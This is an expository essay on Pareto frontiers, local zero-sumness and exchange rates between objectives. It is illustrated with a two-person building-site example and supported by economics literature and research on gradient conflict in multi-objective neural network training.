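Smale uses second-order effects to tell such cases apart. His test is whether the weighted sum of the scores curves downward along the directions in which neither score changes to first order. At (5, 0) these directions are north and south. In the original site problem, a step of 0.1 north lowers each person's score by 0.01 points, so the point passes. In the incinerator problem, the same step raises each person's score by 0.01 points, so the point fails. A point that passes is stable, meaning that if the parties start near it and make only mutually beneficial changes, they end up near it.

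Stability is still a local property. Smale gives an example of two people trading two goods in which one person's preferences violate the usual convexity assumption and some stable points are not efficient. A series of small trades, each good for both people, can end at such a point even though a larger change would make both better off. An observer would see real opposition over every small trade and might wrongly conclude that the two had reached the frontier.

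With concave scores and no limits on the options, this can't happen. Sampaio proves that Pareto stationarity then guarantees "weak" Pareto optimality, which means that no option is better for everyone. This is a slightly weaker condition than being on the frontier. If the fence needs 80 hours and gets them, the roof gets 10, and 10 hours go unused, then no plan is better for both jobs, because the fence is already finished. But giving the unused hours to the roof would be a joint improvement. Roy and colleagues note that if the objectives to be minimized are strictly convex, which corresponds to strictly concave scores, every stationary option is on the frontier. Ann's and Ben's scores are strictly concave, so in their original problem every stationary site is efficient.

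The same distinction arises in training neural networks that must be both accurate and small. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (Varam and AlHajri, 2026) contrasts two kinds of Pareto-stationary point. At a "conflict equilibrium", the gradients cancel although none is zero. At a "composite multi-stationary" point, every objective is stationary by itself. The paper's simplest example is Ann and Ben's problem on a line of length one, with two losses to minimize, ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)². At θ = ½ the gradients are ½ and −½, so this is a conflict equilibrium.

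Varam and AlHajri regard conflict equilibria as failures when one objective matters more than the rest, and they design a training method that doesn't stop at them. In one test, the primary loss has two local minima, and only one of them also minimizes the secondary loss. Five standard methods stop at a conflict equilibrium, while the new method continues to the point that minimizes both losses. The objectives in that test were opposed for small steps, but a point farther away was better for both.

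At θ = ½ no such point exists, because the two losses have their minima at different values of θ. The new method requires each step to make a chosen amount of progress on the secondary loss. Under Varam and AlHajri's formula for two objectives with gradients scaled to equal length, requiring any positive amount of progress makes the primary loss worse if the gradients are exactly opposite. The method can therefore leave the conflict equilibrium, but only by worsening the primary loss.

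## How the room for joint improvement narrows near the frontier

At the site (5, 5), Ann and Ben can agree on many small moves, and at (5, 0) they can agree on none. Their room for agreement shrinks gradually between the two. We can measure it by the share of small random steps that would help both of them.

### The share of small steps that help both

Suppose the site moves a tiny distance in a random direction, with every direction equally likely. To first order, the step helps Ann if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with her gradient, so half of all directions help her. Half help Ben too, but not the same half. If θ is the angle between the two gradients in degrees, Ben's half-circle of helpful directions is Ann's turned through θ, and the two overlap in an arc of 180 − θ degrees. Dividing by the full circle gives

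share of small steps that help both = (180 − θ)/360.

The steps that hurt both people fill an equal arc on the opposite side. The remaining steps, a fraction θ/180 of all steps, help one person and hurt the other.

The formula holds in any number of dimensions. Two gradients that don't lie along one line span a plane, and the part of a step perpendicular to this plane changes neither score to first order. Only the step's projection onto the plane matters, and if every step direction is equally likely, the projection is equally likely to point in any direction within the plane. So the share depends only on θ.

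At the site (5, h), Ann's gradient is (−10, −2h) and Ben's is (10, −2h). The angle between them widens as h falls:

| Site | Angle θ | Steps that help both | Steps that help one and hurt the other | Points each would gain at (5, 0) | Area of sites better for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10) | 53° | 35% | 30% | 100 | 177 |
| (5, 5) | 90° | 25% | 50% | 25 | 28.5 |
| (5, 1) | 157° | 6.3% | 87% | 1 | 0.26 |
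| (5, 0) | 180° | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last column covers every site on the map that both people prefer to the current one, however far away. These sites fill the lens where two discs overlap, one centred on each person's ideal. Close to the frontier, halving h roughly halves the share of helpful directions but cuts the remaining gain to a quarter and the area of the lens to about an eighth. Someone who looked only at directions would therefore overestimate the remaining gain.

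Longer steps are less likely to help both people. From (5, 1), a random step of length 1 helps both only 3.2% of the time, because some directions that initially help both overshoot. A step of length 2 never helps both, since even a step due south lands at (5, −1), which is exactly as good for each of them as (5, 1).

Gradient errors also matter more as the room narrows. *Gradient-Based Multiobjective Optimization with Uncertainties* (2016) points out that their influence grows near the frontier until no direction is certain to improve every objective. At (5, 5), the arc of helpful directions is 90 degrees wide, so due south is still sure to help both Ann and Ben if each misjudges their own gradient by up to 40 degrees. At (5, 1), the arc is only 23 degrees wide, and errors of 12 degrees each are enough to leave no direction that is sure to help both.

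Adding objectives also shrinks the room for joint improvement. If the gradients are all at right angles to one another, each new objective halves the share of small steps that improve them all, from a quarter for two objectives to an eighth for three and 1/256 for eight. *Improving Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms by Means of Edge-Rotated Cones* (2020) uses the same halving to explain why search by random mutation stagnates when there are many objectives. A new objective can also remove the room entirely. At (5, 3), 17% of small steps help both Ann and Ben, but all of those steps hurt Cleo, whose ideal is at (5, 9).

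### When a limit ends agreement suddenly

In the budget example, the share of small changes that help both projects stays at a quarter as long as any units are unused, whether 2 or 28. This is because the two projects' gradients are at right angles at every split. When the last unit goes into use, the share of permitted changes that help both drops to zero.

The amount that both projects can still gain shrinks gradually. At 36 units each, the better splits form a triangle whose two equal sides are 28 units long. At 49 units each, those sides are 2 units long. Two managers who judged only by how easily they agreed on the next small change would not see that they were about to become opposed. They would have to check how much of the budget was left.

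### From positive-sum to zero-sum

Justin Shovelain (2020) describes this gradual narrowing in *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. "Moloch" is a nickname for coordination failures, and the post is about one source of them, "conflicts of optimization". Far from the frontier, there are many ways to improve every criterion, but these become fewer closer to it, and changes become less positive-sum until they are zero-sum. Shovelain's example is a successful job negotiation, in which the two sides first find changes that benefit both, then haggle over something like salary when these run out.

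To call one change "less positive-sum" than another, we have to add Ann's points to Ben's in a common unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer. If their points count equally, the small move along the frontier from (2, 0) to (2.1, 0) is positive-sum, with a total gain of 1.18. If each of Ann's points counts as much as four of Ben's, the same move is zero-sum to first order.

The share of helpful directions avoids this problem. Multiplying all of Ann's scores by 100 makes her gradient longer but doesn't turn it, so θ stays the same. The share does depend on how we measure the options. Recording north–south distances in half-units widens the angle at (5, 5) and lowers the share there from 25% to 15%, because it changes which steps are equally likely when we pick a direction at random. But no change of units, for scores or distances, can turn a share of zero into a positive one or the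 reverse.

Shovelain then takes humanity's ultimate values as one criterion and competitiveness, meaning success in things like politics, war and profit-making, as the other. He expects both to improve until the world reaches the frontier. After that, he expects the world to move along the frontier until competitiveness is at its maximum.

Several readers questioned this last step. Ozzie Gooen asked why we should expect competitiveness to win. MichaelA argued that the model allows movement towards either end, or back and forth, and need not lead to an extreme. Shovelain agreed that the model doesn't determine the direction. The direction comes from his definition of competitiveness as the ways that systems statistically tend to evolve, because things that spread and last become more common.

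That reply concedes the geometric point. It also makes the slide towards competitiveness nearly true by definition, so the important claim is that whatever tends to prevail differs from what people value. Shovelain calls this assumption probably true, but the frontier gives no evidence for it. Ann and Ben's map likewise doesn't show where the site will end up. If Ann alone controls the site, it will move from (2, 0) to her ideal, and if Ben alone controls it, it will move to his. If every move needs both people's consent, it will stay at (2, 0).

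A third commenter, toonalfrink, suggested that people stuck trading one good thing for another should look for a third to work on. This can work when the third objective depends on something that can change without affecting the first two. Ann and Ben can't both gain from moving the building, but if neither cares how well it is insulated, they can still cut its heating bill without lowering either score.

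### A procedure that stops at the frontier

Random steps rarely find joint improvements when few directions offer them. Multiple-gradient descent, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, instead calculates a direction that improves every objective. It finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and moves the option in that direction. It repeats this until the shortest average is zero, which is the condition for Pareto stationarity. "Descent" refers to minimizing objectives, but the method works equally well for maximizing them.

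If two gradients are drawn as arrows from a common starting point, their weighted averages are the arrows from that point to the segment joining their tips. The shortest average ends at the point on the segment nearest the start. If that point lies between the tips, the shortest average is perpendicular to the segment, so both gradients extend equally far in its direction and both scores rise at the same rate. Ye and Liu (2021), in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*, describe this direction as the one that makes the slowest-improving objective improve as fast as possible for a given step length.

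Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022) give a formula for the weights in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, but in the site example we can find them directly. At (2, 3), Ann's gradient is (−4, −6) and Ben's is (16, −6). If Ann's gradient has weight w and Ben's has weight 1 − w, their weighted average is (16 − 20w, −6). This is shortest when the first number is zero, so Ann's weight is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2. The average is then (0, −6), which points due south.

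If each step is a quarter of this average, the site moves from (2, 3) to (2, 1.5), then to (2, 0.75), halving its distance to the frontier each time. The weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, so the site moves in a straight line toward (2, 0), where the average is zero. Along the way, Ann's score rises from 87 toward 96 and Ben's from 27 toward 36. Each of them gains 6.75 points from the first step but only 1.69 from the second. At (2, 0), their scores are locally zero-sum if Ann's points count four times as much as Ben's, which is the ratio of the weights.

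The length of the shortest average also shows how close the procedure is to stopping. For sites between the two ideals, it is twice the distance to the frontier. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) uses this length to measure progress. It proves that for smooth objectives and suitable step sizes, the smallest length reached in T steps is at most a constant divided by √T, so taking four times as many steps halves the bound. A length of zero doesn't prove that an option is efficient, as the incinerator at (5, 0) showed.

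The procedure's stopping point depends on its starting point, which Ye and Liu consider a key disadvantage. If it starts at (8, 3), it stops at (8, 0), where Ann has 36 points and Ben has 96. If it starts at (−3, 4), which is west of both ideals, the shortest average is Ann's gradient, so the site moves straight to her ideal and stops, leaving Ben with 0. Ben still gains more than Ann, because he started at −85.

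The path also depends on the units of the scores. If we multiply Ann's scores by 100, the shortest average at (2, 3) turns south-east, towards Ben's ideal. Ann still gains, but measured in the original points, Ben gains 100 times as fast. Short gradients dominate the average. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, where they trained small neural networks to answer questions about coloured grids and to draw such grids from descriptions. The gradient for drawing was much shorter than the one for answering questions. Under multiple-gradient descent, the networks drew almost perfectly but answered only 39% of questions correctly, compared with 63% when the researchers added the gradients.

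A different drawback of adding the gradients is that it can leave one person worse off than at the start. From (2, 3), it takes the site along a straight line to (5, 0), where the unweighted total is highest. Ann's score rises from 87 to 87.5 and then falls to 75. Her loss comes from the choice of weights, since at every point before (5, 0) a move due south would have helped both people.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found a similar rise and fall when they trained language models to be accurate, concise and clear. With fixed weights, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems peaked and then dropped by 15 percentage points, to 36%. They prove that a small training step on a combined score improves performance on a goal if answers that do well on the combined score also tend to do well on that goal. This tendency can reverse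 as the model changes, even when the goals don't inherently conflict. With another model, eight of the ten methods they tested improved performance on all three goals. So a model that starts to do worse on one goal during training has not necessarily reached the frontier.

### Does conflict grow during training?

Researchers who train a model on several goals can measure the angle between the goals' gradients during training. They usually report its cosine, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If training leaves less and less room for joint improvement, the cosine should fall towards −1.

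A fall over time doesn't establish this by itself, because many other things change during training. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots and other controllers. They report that objectives often align early but conflict more as the controllers approach the frontier, though they infer closeness to the frontier from the stage of training. In their harder tasks, the cosine between the objectives' gradients was eventually negative in 30% to 55% of steps. Gradients pointing in unrelated random directions would have a negative cosine about half the time, whereas exact gradients on the frontier would point in opposite directions at every step.

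A better test compares models that have trained for equally long but made different amounts of progress. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model trained for 100 steps to be both helpful and harmless, using four ways of combining the two gradients. These methods draw on rebalancing, which reduces the influence of the longer gradient when the two are compatible, and conflict removal, which takes out the part of each gradient that opposes the other when the cosine between them is negative.

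| Method | Cosine, steps 1–33 | Cosine, steps 67–100 | Updates in conflict, steps 67–100 | Helpfulness, steps 81–100 | Harmlessness, steps 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing and conflict removal | 0.661 | 0.265 | 19.1% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Rebalancing only | 0.661 | 0.398 | 12.5% | 1.49 | 2.00 |
| Conflict removal only | 0.690 | 0.522 | 0% | 1.17 | 1.77 |
| Neither | 0.692 | 0.523 | 0% | 1.15 | 1.74 |

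The cosine fell under all four methods, and it fell furthest where both scores rose most. Only the two methods that made more progress ever had a negative cosine, and only in the last third of training. All four ran for the same number of steps, so the length of training can't explain the difference.

The last two of the four rows describe what was in effect the same method, because no conflicts arose in the third row and conflict removal was never triggered. That leaves only a comparison between training with and without rebalancing, and rebalancing may have changed the angle in some way unrelated to progress. Joint gains were also still possible. A cosine of 0.265 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, at which 29% of small random steps would help both goals, compared with 36% at the initial cosine of 0.661. The results fit a gradual narrowing, but they come from well short of the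 frontier.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments with coloured grids are weak evidence to the contrary. Their 63 training runs covered seven ways of combining gradients, three mixtures of data and three random seeds. By the end, the average cosine was within 0.003 of zero for six of the seven methods, whether the networks had done well or badly. Removing more of the conflict from the updates hardly changed the average of the two accuracies, but there was very little conflict to remove. Most of the networks could also draw almost perfectly, so the drawing objective had little left to gain at the other's expense.

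Across those runs, a lower cosine went with higher accuracy at the same point in training, as expected from the geometry, with a rank correlation of −0.32. But the relationship was unstable, and among the networks that had mastered drawing, no measure of how strongly the gradients opposed each other had a correlation with accuracy stronger than 0.23 in either direction. Average accuracy is also a poor substitute for distance from the frontier. None of these training experiments measured that distance, though economists estimate it for firms.

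## The slope of the frontier as an exchange rate

On the frontier, Ann can gain only if Ben loses, but his loss may be several times her gain or a small fraction of it. The steepness of the frontier's slope is the exchange rate, the number of points one person gives up for each point the other gains in a small move along the frontier.

### Calculating the rate

At the site (s, 0), Ann scores 100 − s² and Ben scores 100 − (10 − s)². As the site moves east, Ann's score changes by −2s per unit of distance and Ben's by 2(10 − s). Dividing the second rate by the first gives the slope:

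change in Ben's score per point of change in Ann's = −(10 − s)/s.

| Site | Ann's change per unit moved east | Ben's change per unit moved east | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | −4 | +16 | −4 |
| (5, 0) | −10 | +10 | −1 |
| (8, 0) | −16 | +4 | −0.25 |

At (2, 0), Ben loses about four points for each point Ann gains, and Ann loses about a quarter of a point for each point Ben gains. Ben loses more per point Ann gains as the site approaches her ideal, because each step towards it helps her less and hurts him more.

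In the budget example, the squares of the two projects' scores add up to 100 along the frontier, so the slope is minus the first score divided by the second. With 64 units for the first project and 36 for the second, the scores are 8 and 6, so the slope is −8/6, or about −1.33.

A frontier made of separate options has no slope, but we can still compare two options at a time. Replacing the Beetle with the BMW costs €522 for each extra km/h of top speed, and replacing the BMW with the Ferrari costs €2,273 for each extra km/h. Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, calls a ratio like this a trade-off. She reserves "trade-off rate" for the value the ratio approaches as the change becomes very small, so the cars have no trade-off rates.

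### The same number as a weight and a multiplier

The exchange rate is also the ratio of the weights that keep a weighted total constant to first order along the frontier. At (2, 0), the weights are 4 for Ann and 1 for Ben. At the 64/36 split, they are 4 for the first project and 3 for the second.

A third way to reach the number is to hold one person's score fixed and maximize the other's, as Edgeworth does in one of his derivations of the contract curve. Suppose Ann must get at least 96 points. The best site for Ben is then (2, 0), where he gets 36. To find it, we can look for a constant c, called a multiplier, that makes

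Ben's score + c × (Ann's score − 96)

stationary, meaning that small moves leave it unchanged to first order. A small move east from (2, 0) raises Ben's score at a rate of 16 and lowers Ann's at a rate of 4, so c is 4. Edgeworth subtracts the second term instead of adding it, so his constant would be −4.

The multiplier measures how fast Ben's score falls as Ann's guarantee rises. If we raise the guarantee from 96 to 96.1, the best site for Ben moves to about (1.975, 0), and his score falls by 0.403. This is slightly more than four times the increase because the multiplier is exact only for an infinitely small increase.

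Miettinen presents a theorem by Chankong and Haimes that multipliers equal trade-off rates if the gradients of the binding limits are linearly independent, the solution passes a second-order test for a maximum or minimum, and each binding limit has a positive multiplier. So a program that finds an efficient option by this method also finds the exchange rate there, without calculating the rest of the frontier.

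With three people, the exchange rate between two of them depends on what happens to the third. Suppose Cleo, whose ideal is (5, 9), also has a say, and the site is at (4, 3). The weights that balance the three gradients there are 13 for Ann, 7 for Ben and 10 for Cleo. If the site moves so that Cleo's score stays the same, Ben loses 13/7 points, or about 1.86, for each point Ann gains. If it moves due west instead, Ann gains 8 points per unit of distance, while Ben loses 12 and Cleo loses 2. Ben loses only 1.5 points for each point Ann gains, because part of the loss falls on Cleo. Miettinen calls the first rate partial and the second total.

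### Why the rate holds only for small moves

At (5, 0), the exchange rate is one point for one point. If it stayed the same, moving the site one unit west would give Ann 10 points and cost Ben 10. In fact Ann gains 9 and Ben loses 11, so their total falls from 150 to 148. Longer moves depart further from the estimate:

| Distance moved west from (5, 0) | Ann gains | Ben loses | Ben's loss per point Ann gains | New total |
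|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 149.98 |
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 1.22 | 148 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 | 1.5 | 142 |
| 5 | 25 | 75 | 3 | 100 |

A move of h units in either direction lowers the total by 2h², a second-order loss. For example, if the site moves one unit east, Ben gains 9 and Ann loses 11. Because the frontier bulges outward, the losing side in a trade of any size gives up more than the slope at the starting point implies.

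A straight frontier has no second-order loss. When Ann and Ben score sites at 10 minus the distance, their total is always 10 along the frontier. The roof and the fence trade at a constant rate when they compete for the last 10 hours. In both examples, trades along the frontier are exactly constant-sum, whatever their size. This does not hold for moves that start off the frontier. At (5, 5), for example, Ann and Ben each score 2.9 by plain distance, and both can rise to 5.

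### Where the rate reaches zero or infinity

As the site approaches Ann's ideal at (0, 0), the rate at which Ben loses points for each point Ann gains rises without limit. The rate is 99 at (0.1, 0) and 999 at (0.01, 0). It is infinite at Ann's ideal, where the frontier is vertical, and zero at Ben's ideal, where the frontier is horizontal.

Edgeworth uses this behaviour to find the ends of the "pure" part of the contract curve, where the two people's interests conflict. An end generally occurs where one person's utility changes at a rate of zero, or at an infinite rate, as the parties move along the curve. Ann and Ben's ideals are ends of the first kind. The budget example has ends of the second kind, because a project's score rises very quickly with its first few units. When the first project has all 100 units, transferring 0.01 units gives the second project 0.1 points and takes 0.0005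 points from the first, a ratio of 200 to 1. Transferring 0.0001 units gives a ratio of 2,000 to 1.

Kuhn and Tucker had already proposed excluding some points like these. Geoffrion's 1967 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, published as a journal article in 1968, gives a definition that doesn't depend on gradients. An efficient option is properly efficient if there is a finite number M such that, whenever another available option improves one objective, the gain is at most M times the loss in at least one other objective.

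The site (2, 0) is properly efficient with M equal to 4. No other site on the map gives one person more than four points for each point the other loses, because (2, 0) has the highest total when Ann's points count four times. If another site gave Ben more than four times what Ann lost, that weighted total would be higher there. Ann's ideal is efficient but not properly efficient. Moving the site h units from her ideal towards Ben gives him 20/h − 1 points for each point Ann loses, so no finite M covers every such move.

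Geoffrion excludes such options for a reason close to Kuhn and Tucker's, which applies only to someone who still wants more of the objective that could increase. Ann places no value on Ben's gain, so that reason doesn't justify leaving her ideal.

The new definition also excludes a case that Kuhn and Tucker's test allows. Geoffrion's example has one variable, x, which can't be negative, and two objectives, x² and −x³. At x = 0, both rates of change are zero, so a test based on first-order gains doesn't exclude the point. But raising x to 0.01 increases the first objective by 0.0001 and reduces the second by only 0.000001. The ratio of gain to loss is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

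Excluding such points usually removes very little of the frontier. Geoffrion notes that if the objectives are continuous and concave and the options form a closed convex set, every excluded outcome is the limit of a sequence of properly efficient ones. In the site example, only the two ideals are excluded, and there are properly efficient sites arbitrarily close to each.

Miettinen explains that, for convex problems, a multiplier of zero also identifies these points. Suppose we maximize Ann's score while guaranteeing Ben at least 0 points. The solution is Ann's ideal, where Ben gets exactly 0. Raising his guarantee to 0.1 would lower her score by only 0.000025 points. To first order, her score doesn't change, so the multiplier is zero.

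Whether an option is properly efficient can depend on how people score it, even when their rankings stay the same. If Ann and Ben use plain distance, moving the site away from Ann's ideal never gives Ben more than one point for each point Ann loses, so her ideal is properly efficient with M equal to 1.

### How units affect the rate

If we multiply all of Ann's scores by 100, each of her new points is worth a hundredth of an old one. The exchange rate at (2, 0) falls from four of Ben's points per point of Ann's to 0.04. Adding a constant to her scores wouldn't change the rate.

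Multiplying either person's points by a positive number changes the size of the exchange rate but not the sign of the slope, so one person's gain is still the other's loss whatever units we use. Because the size depends on the units, a rate of 1 doesn't mean that two people are making equal sacrifices unless we have some other reason to treat their points as equal.

This affects methods that use the slope to recommend a point on the frontier. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) builds on Geoffrion's definition to identify "knees". For each efficient option, it calculates a slightly adjusted version of the largest nearby trade-off ratio, then selects the option where this ratio is smallest. At a knee, even the most favourable small trade yields relatively little gain in one objective for the loss in another.

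Without the adjustment, Ann and Ben's knee is (5, 0). From there, neither person can gain more than one point for each point the other loses, whereas at any other site one of them can. If we multiply Ann's scores by 100, the knee moves to about (0.1, 0), almost at her ideal. Someone who wants to use a knee as a compromise therefore has to decide first how to scale the objectives. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* cautions that knees needn't lie in the middle of the frontier and that there may be several local ones.

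### What people will accept

At (2, 0), four of Ben's points trade for one of Ann's. This rate comes from the map and the two scoring formulas, not from Ann valuing her points four times as much as his. She doesn't value his points at all, and would refuse to give up one of hers for any number of them.

Suppose a town planner chooses the site and cares about both people. She values one point for Ann as much as two for Ben, so she would give up at most two of Ben's points to gain one for Ann. This two-to-one rate is her marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which she is willing to trade one objective for the other. The slope of the frontier is the marginal rate of transformation, the rate at which the available options let her trade them.

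If the site starts at (2, 0), moving it east gives Ben about four points for each point that Ann loses. The planner needs only two, so she moves it. She stops at about (3.33, 0), where the rate has fallen to two for one, Ann has 88.9 points, and Ben has 55.6. A planner who counted their points equally would continue to (5, 0). The two planners choose different sites, but the exchange rate at any given site is the same for both.

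Miettinen makes this distinction in general terms. The trade-off rate is a mathematical property of the problem that the decision-maker can't affect, while the marginal rate of substitution describes the decision-maker's preferences. On a smooth frontier, the two rates are equal at the final choice. Before that, the difference between them shows which way to move. If Ann chooses alone, however, the site ends up at her ideal, where the exchange rate is infinite.

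The exchange rate doesn't determine what is fair either, because it depends on how each person's scores are scaled. At (2, 0), Ben would gain four points for each point Ann lost, so it may seem that she ought to accept the loss. If we multiply her scores by 100, she would lose 25 points for each point he gained, and it may seem that she ought to refuse. To decide between these views, we need a reason for comparing her points with his, and neither person's preferences provide one.

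Edgeworth leaves the choice between points on the contract curve to competition or ethical motives. He says that total utility is a "relative maximum" at every point on the pure part of the curve, meaning a maximum subject to the condition that the parties never move against either person's preference. Ann and Ben's total is 132 at (2, 0) and 150 at (5, 0), so (2, 0) is not a maximum in the ordinary sense, but it can still be a relative maximum because Ann would object to any move from there to (5, 0).

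### Do the weights explain the choice?

When the set of available outcomes is convex, every outcome on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the scores. Anyone who chooses an efficient option can therefore be described as if they were maximizing such a sum, but the weights may not reflect their values.

Nisan (2013), in the LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, goes further and argues that people have a reason to adopt such weights. Nisan credits the theorem to Stuart Armstrong and considers someone who cares about several things, such as their own welfare, their family's and everyone else's, and who chooses one policy to cover all their future decisions. They can also choose between policies at random, which makes the set of expected outcomes convex. If their policy is efficient, it therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the things they care about. If it isn't, some policy that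 maximizes a weighted sum would give them more of at least one of those things and no less of any other. Nisan describes the ratio of two weights as the rate at which the person should be willing to trade one value for another.

The argument is strongest when someone makes several decisions. Suppose Ann and Ben need two buildings, and each person's overall score is the sum of their scores for the two sites. If the first building goes at (2, 0) and the second at (8, 0), each person gets 132 points. Either site would be efficient for a single building, but the exchange rates differ. For each point Ann gains, Ben loses four points at the first site and only a quarter of a point at the second. Moving both buildings to (5, 0) gives each person 150. Whenever two such decisions have different exchange rates, both people can gain if each gives up points on the decision where the other gains more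 per point given up.

In the comments, Wei Dai objected that a procedure can always pick efficient outcomes without maximizing any one weighted sum, because the weights may change with the options. Consider a rule that picks the efficient site where Ann and Ben have equal scores. On the open map it picks (5, 0), which corresponds to equal weights. Suppose they can build only along a road that runs north-east through (5, 2). The rule then picks (5, 2), where each scores 71. A small move north-east from there lowers Ann's score by 14 points for every 6 points Ben gains, so the corresponding weights are 3 for Ann and 7 for Ben. Keeping the equal weights from the open map would have led to (4, 1), where Ann scores 83 and Ben scores 63.

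Wei Dai also pointed out that the weights may be known too late to help choose an outcome. One could choose an efficient outcome by some bargaining rule, calculate the weights from the frontier's slope at that point, and program a machine to maximize the weighted sum, but the machine would select the outcome already chosen. Another commenter called the weights "descriptive, not prescriptive".

Nisan answered that someone who can commit in advance makes only one decision, which policy to adopt. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally likely to have the open map or only the road, and don't yet know which. Under the equal-score rule, each expects an average of 73 points. If they agree instead to build at (6, 0) on the open map and at (4, 1) on the road, Ann gets 64 on the open map and 83 on the road, while Ben gets 84 and 63, so each expects 73.5. The equal-score rule is therefore inefficient as a policy,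 even though it is efficient in each case separately.

Gaining that extra half point means that one of them will end up well behind the other whichever case arises. Whether they should accept this depends on whether they care only about their expected scores or also about equality in the actual result. Wei Dai also replied that different beliefs about how likely the cases are would lead to different weights, so the weights still wouldn't describe the procedure itself. Nisan accepted that the theorem doesn't help people work out what their weights should be.

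Another objection in the comments concerns things that are useful only together. In the commenter's example, someone who needs both food and water can have 100 units of each, which keeps them alive for about 100 days, or 1,000 units of just one, which keeps them alive for about one day. Tossing a coin to decide which 1,000 units to take gives an expected 500 units of each. That looks better than 100 of each, but the person still dies after about a day. Food and water are the wrong objectives here because the person wants to survive, and the value of each depends on how much they have of the other. A weighted sum of expected amounts is a sensible guide only if more of each thing is worth having regardless of how much there is of the others.

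The weights inferred from a single choice are weak evidence about anyone's values. If the building stands at (2, 0), an observer can calculate that Ann's points count four times as much as Ben's in the sum that this site maximizes. But the site could equally have resulted from a coin toss, a cheap plot of land, or Ann's greater patience in negotiations.

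## Where the simple picture fails

Ann and Ben's problem is unusually simple. It involves only two people, their frontier is smooth and bulges outward, and if no small move from a site helps them both, no large move does either. When a problem lacks some of these properties, it is still true by definition that nobody on the frontier can gain unless somebody loses. But there may be no definite rate of exchange, and an outcome off the frontier is easier to mistake for one on it.

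### Flat stretches

Suppose Ann and Ben can choose between the outcomes (10, 3) and (10, 5), with Ann's score first, and no option gives Ann more than 10. Moving from (10, 3) to (10, 5) gives Ben two more points and leaves Ann's score unchanged. But no option is better than (10, 3) for both of them, because Ann can't gain. This makes (10, 3) weakly efficient, or weakly Pareto optimal, like the plan that left 10 hours unused once the fence was finished.

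The outcome (10, 3) is not on the frontier, so Ben can gain without Ann losing. Anyone who looks only for changes that help both of them will stop there too early.

Flat stretches arise when someone has many equally good favourites. Suppose Ann gives 100 points to every site within two units of (0, 0). If the building stands at (0, 0), moving it to (2, 0) leaves her score at 100 and raises Ben's from 0 to 36. The efficient sites now run from (2, 0) to (10, 0). In the original example, every move from Ann's ideal towards Ben's lowered her score, even though the exchange rate at her ideal was infinite.

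*The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) describes the same effect in evolution. If many body shapes are equally good at one task, a species that performs only that task can drift among them. If the species also performs a second task, selection favours whichever of them is best at it.

### Separate options

Three options that give Ann and Ben (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) points are all efficient, and any switch between them hurts one of the two. As with the cars, the frontier has no slope, only a ratio for each switch. Switching from (10, 0) to (6, 6) gives Ben 1.5 points for each point Ann loses, while switching from (6, 6) to (0, 10) gives him only 0.67. A direct switch from (10, 0) to (0, 10) trades their points one for one, which doesn't show either of those ratios.

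Health economists therefore compare neighbouring options. *Cost-effectiveness of different strategies for diagnosis of uncomplicated urinary tract infections* lists diagnostic strategies from cheapest to most expensive and removes the dominated ones. It then calculates the extra cost of moving from each remaining strategy to the next, per additional woman correctly classified.

The outcome (6, 6) has the highest weighted total whenever one of Ann's points counts for between two-thirds and one and a half of Ben's, so no single pair of weights describes the trade-off there. Local zero-sumness doesn't apply at this point, but neither Ann nor Ben can gain unless the other loses.

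### Dents and lotteries

Now suppose the middle option gives (4, 4) instead of (6, 6). Neither of the other options dominates it, since (10, 0) is worse for Ben and (0, 10) is worse for Ann. But if they toss a fair coin to choose between those two, Ann and Ben each expect 5 points, which is better for both than (4, 4). Any lottery between the two that gives (10, 0) a chance of more than 40% and less than 60% is also better for both.

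Health economists use the term "extended dominance" when no single option dominates an option, but some combination of two others costs less and achieves more. *An evaluation of liquid-based cytology and human papillomavirus testing*, a study of cervical screening in the UK, uses the term this way and leaves such options off the frontier. *Public health impact of catch-up vaccination or additional booster doses*, a study of malaria vaccination, also leaves them off. A health service can combine two options without a coin toss by offering one to some patients and the other to the rest.

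Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, show that a mixture of actions can do better than any single action. In their example, a learner can set a variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, with expected rewards of (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). If the first reward must average at least 0.25, the best single action for the second reward is to leave the variable alone, which gives 0.25. Setting it to 0 half the time and to 1 the other half also meets the requirement and gives 0.5. Elahi and colleagues prove that an option is on the frontier of expected outcomes exactly when no mixture of the other options dominates it, so comparing options two at a time is not enough to identify the frontier.

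Lotteries between two outcomes produce expected outcomes on the straight line between them, so they help only where the frontier bends inward. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), which studies trade-offs between a decision-maker's performance and fairness, similarly proves that random policies enlarge the frontier if and only if the frontier without them has the wrong curvature. In the original site example, the frontier bulges outward, so a coin toss between the two ideals gives Ann and Ben an expected 50 points each, less than the 75 they each get at (5, 0).

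The two projects whose scores were a²/100 and b²/100 do have a dented frontier. Although they are locally zero-sum at an even split, tossing a coin to decide which project gets the whole budget would double each project's expected score from 25 to 50.

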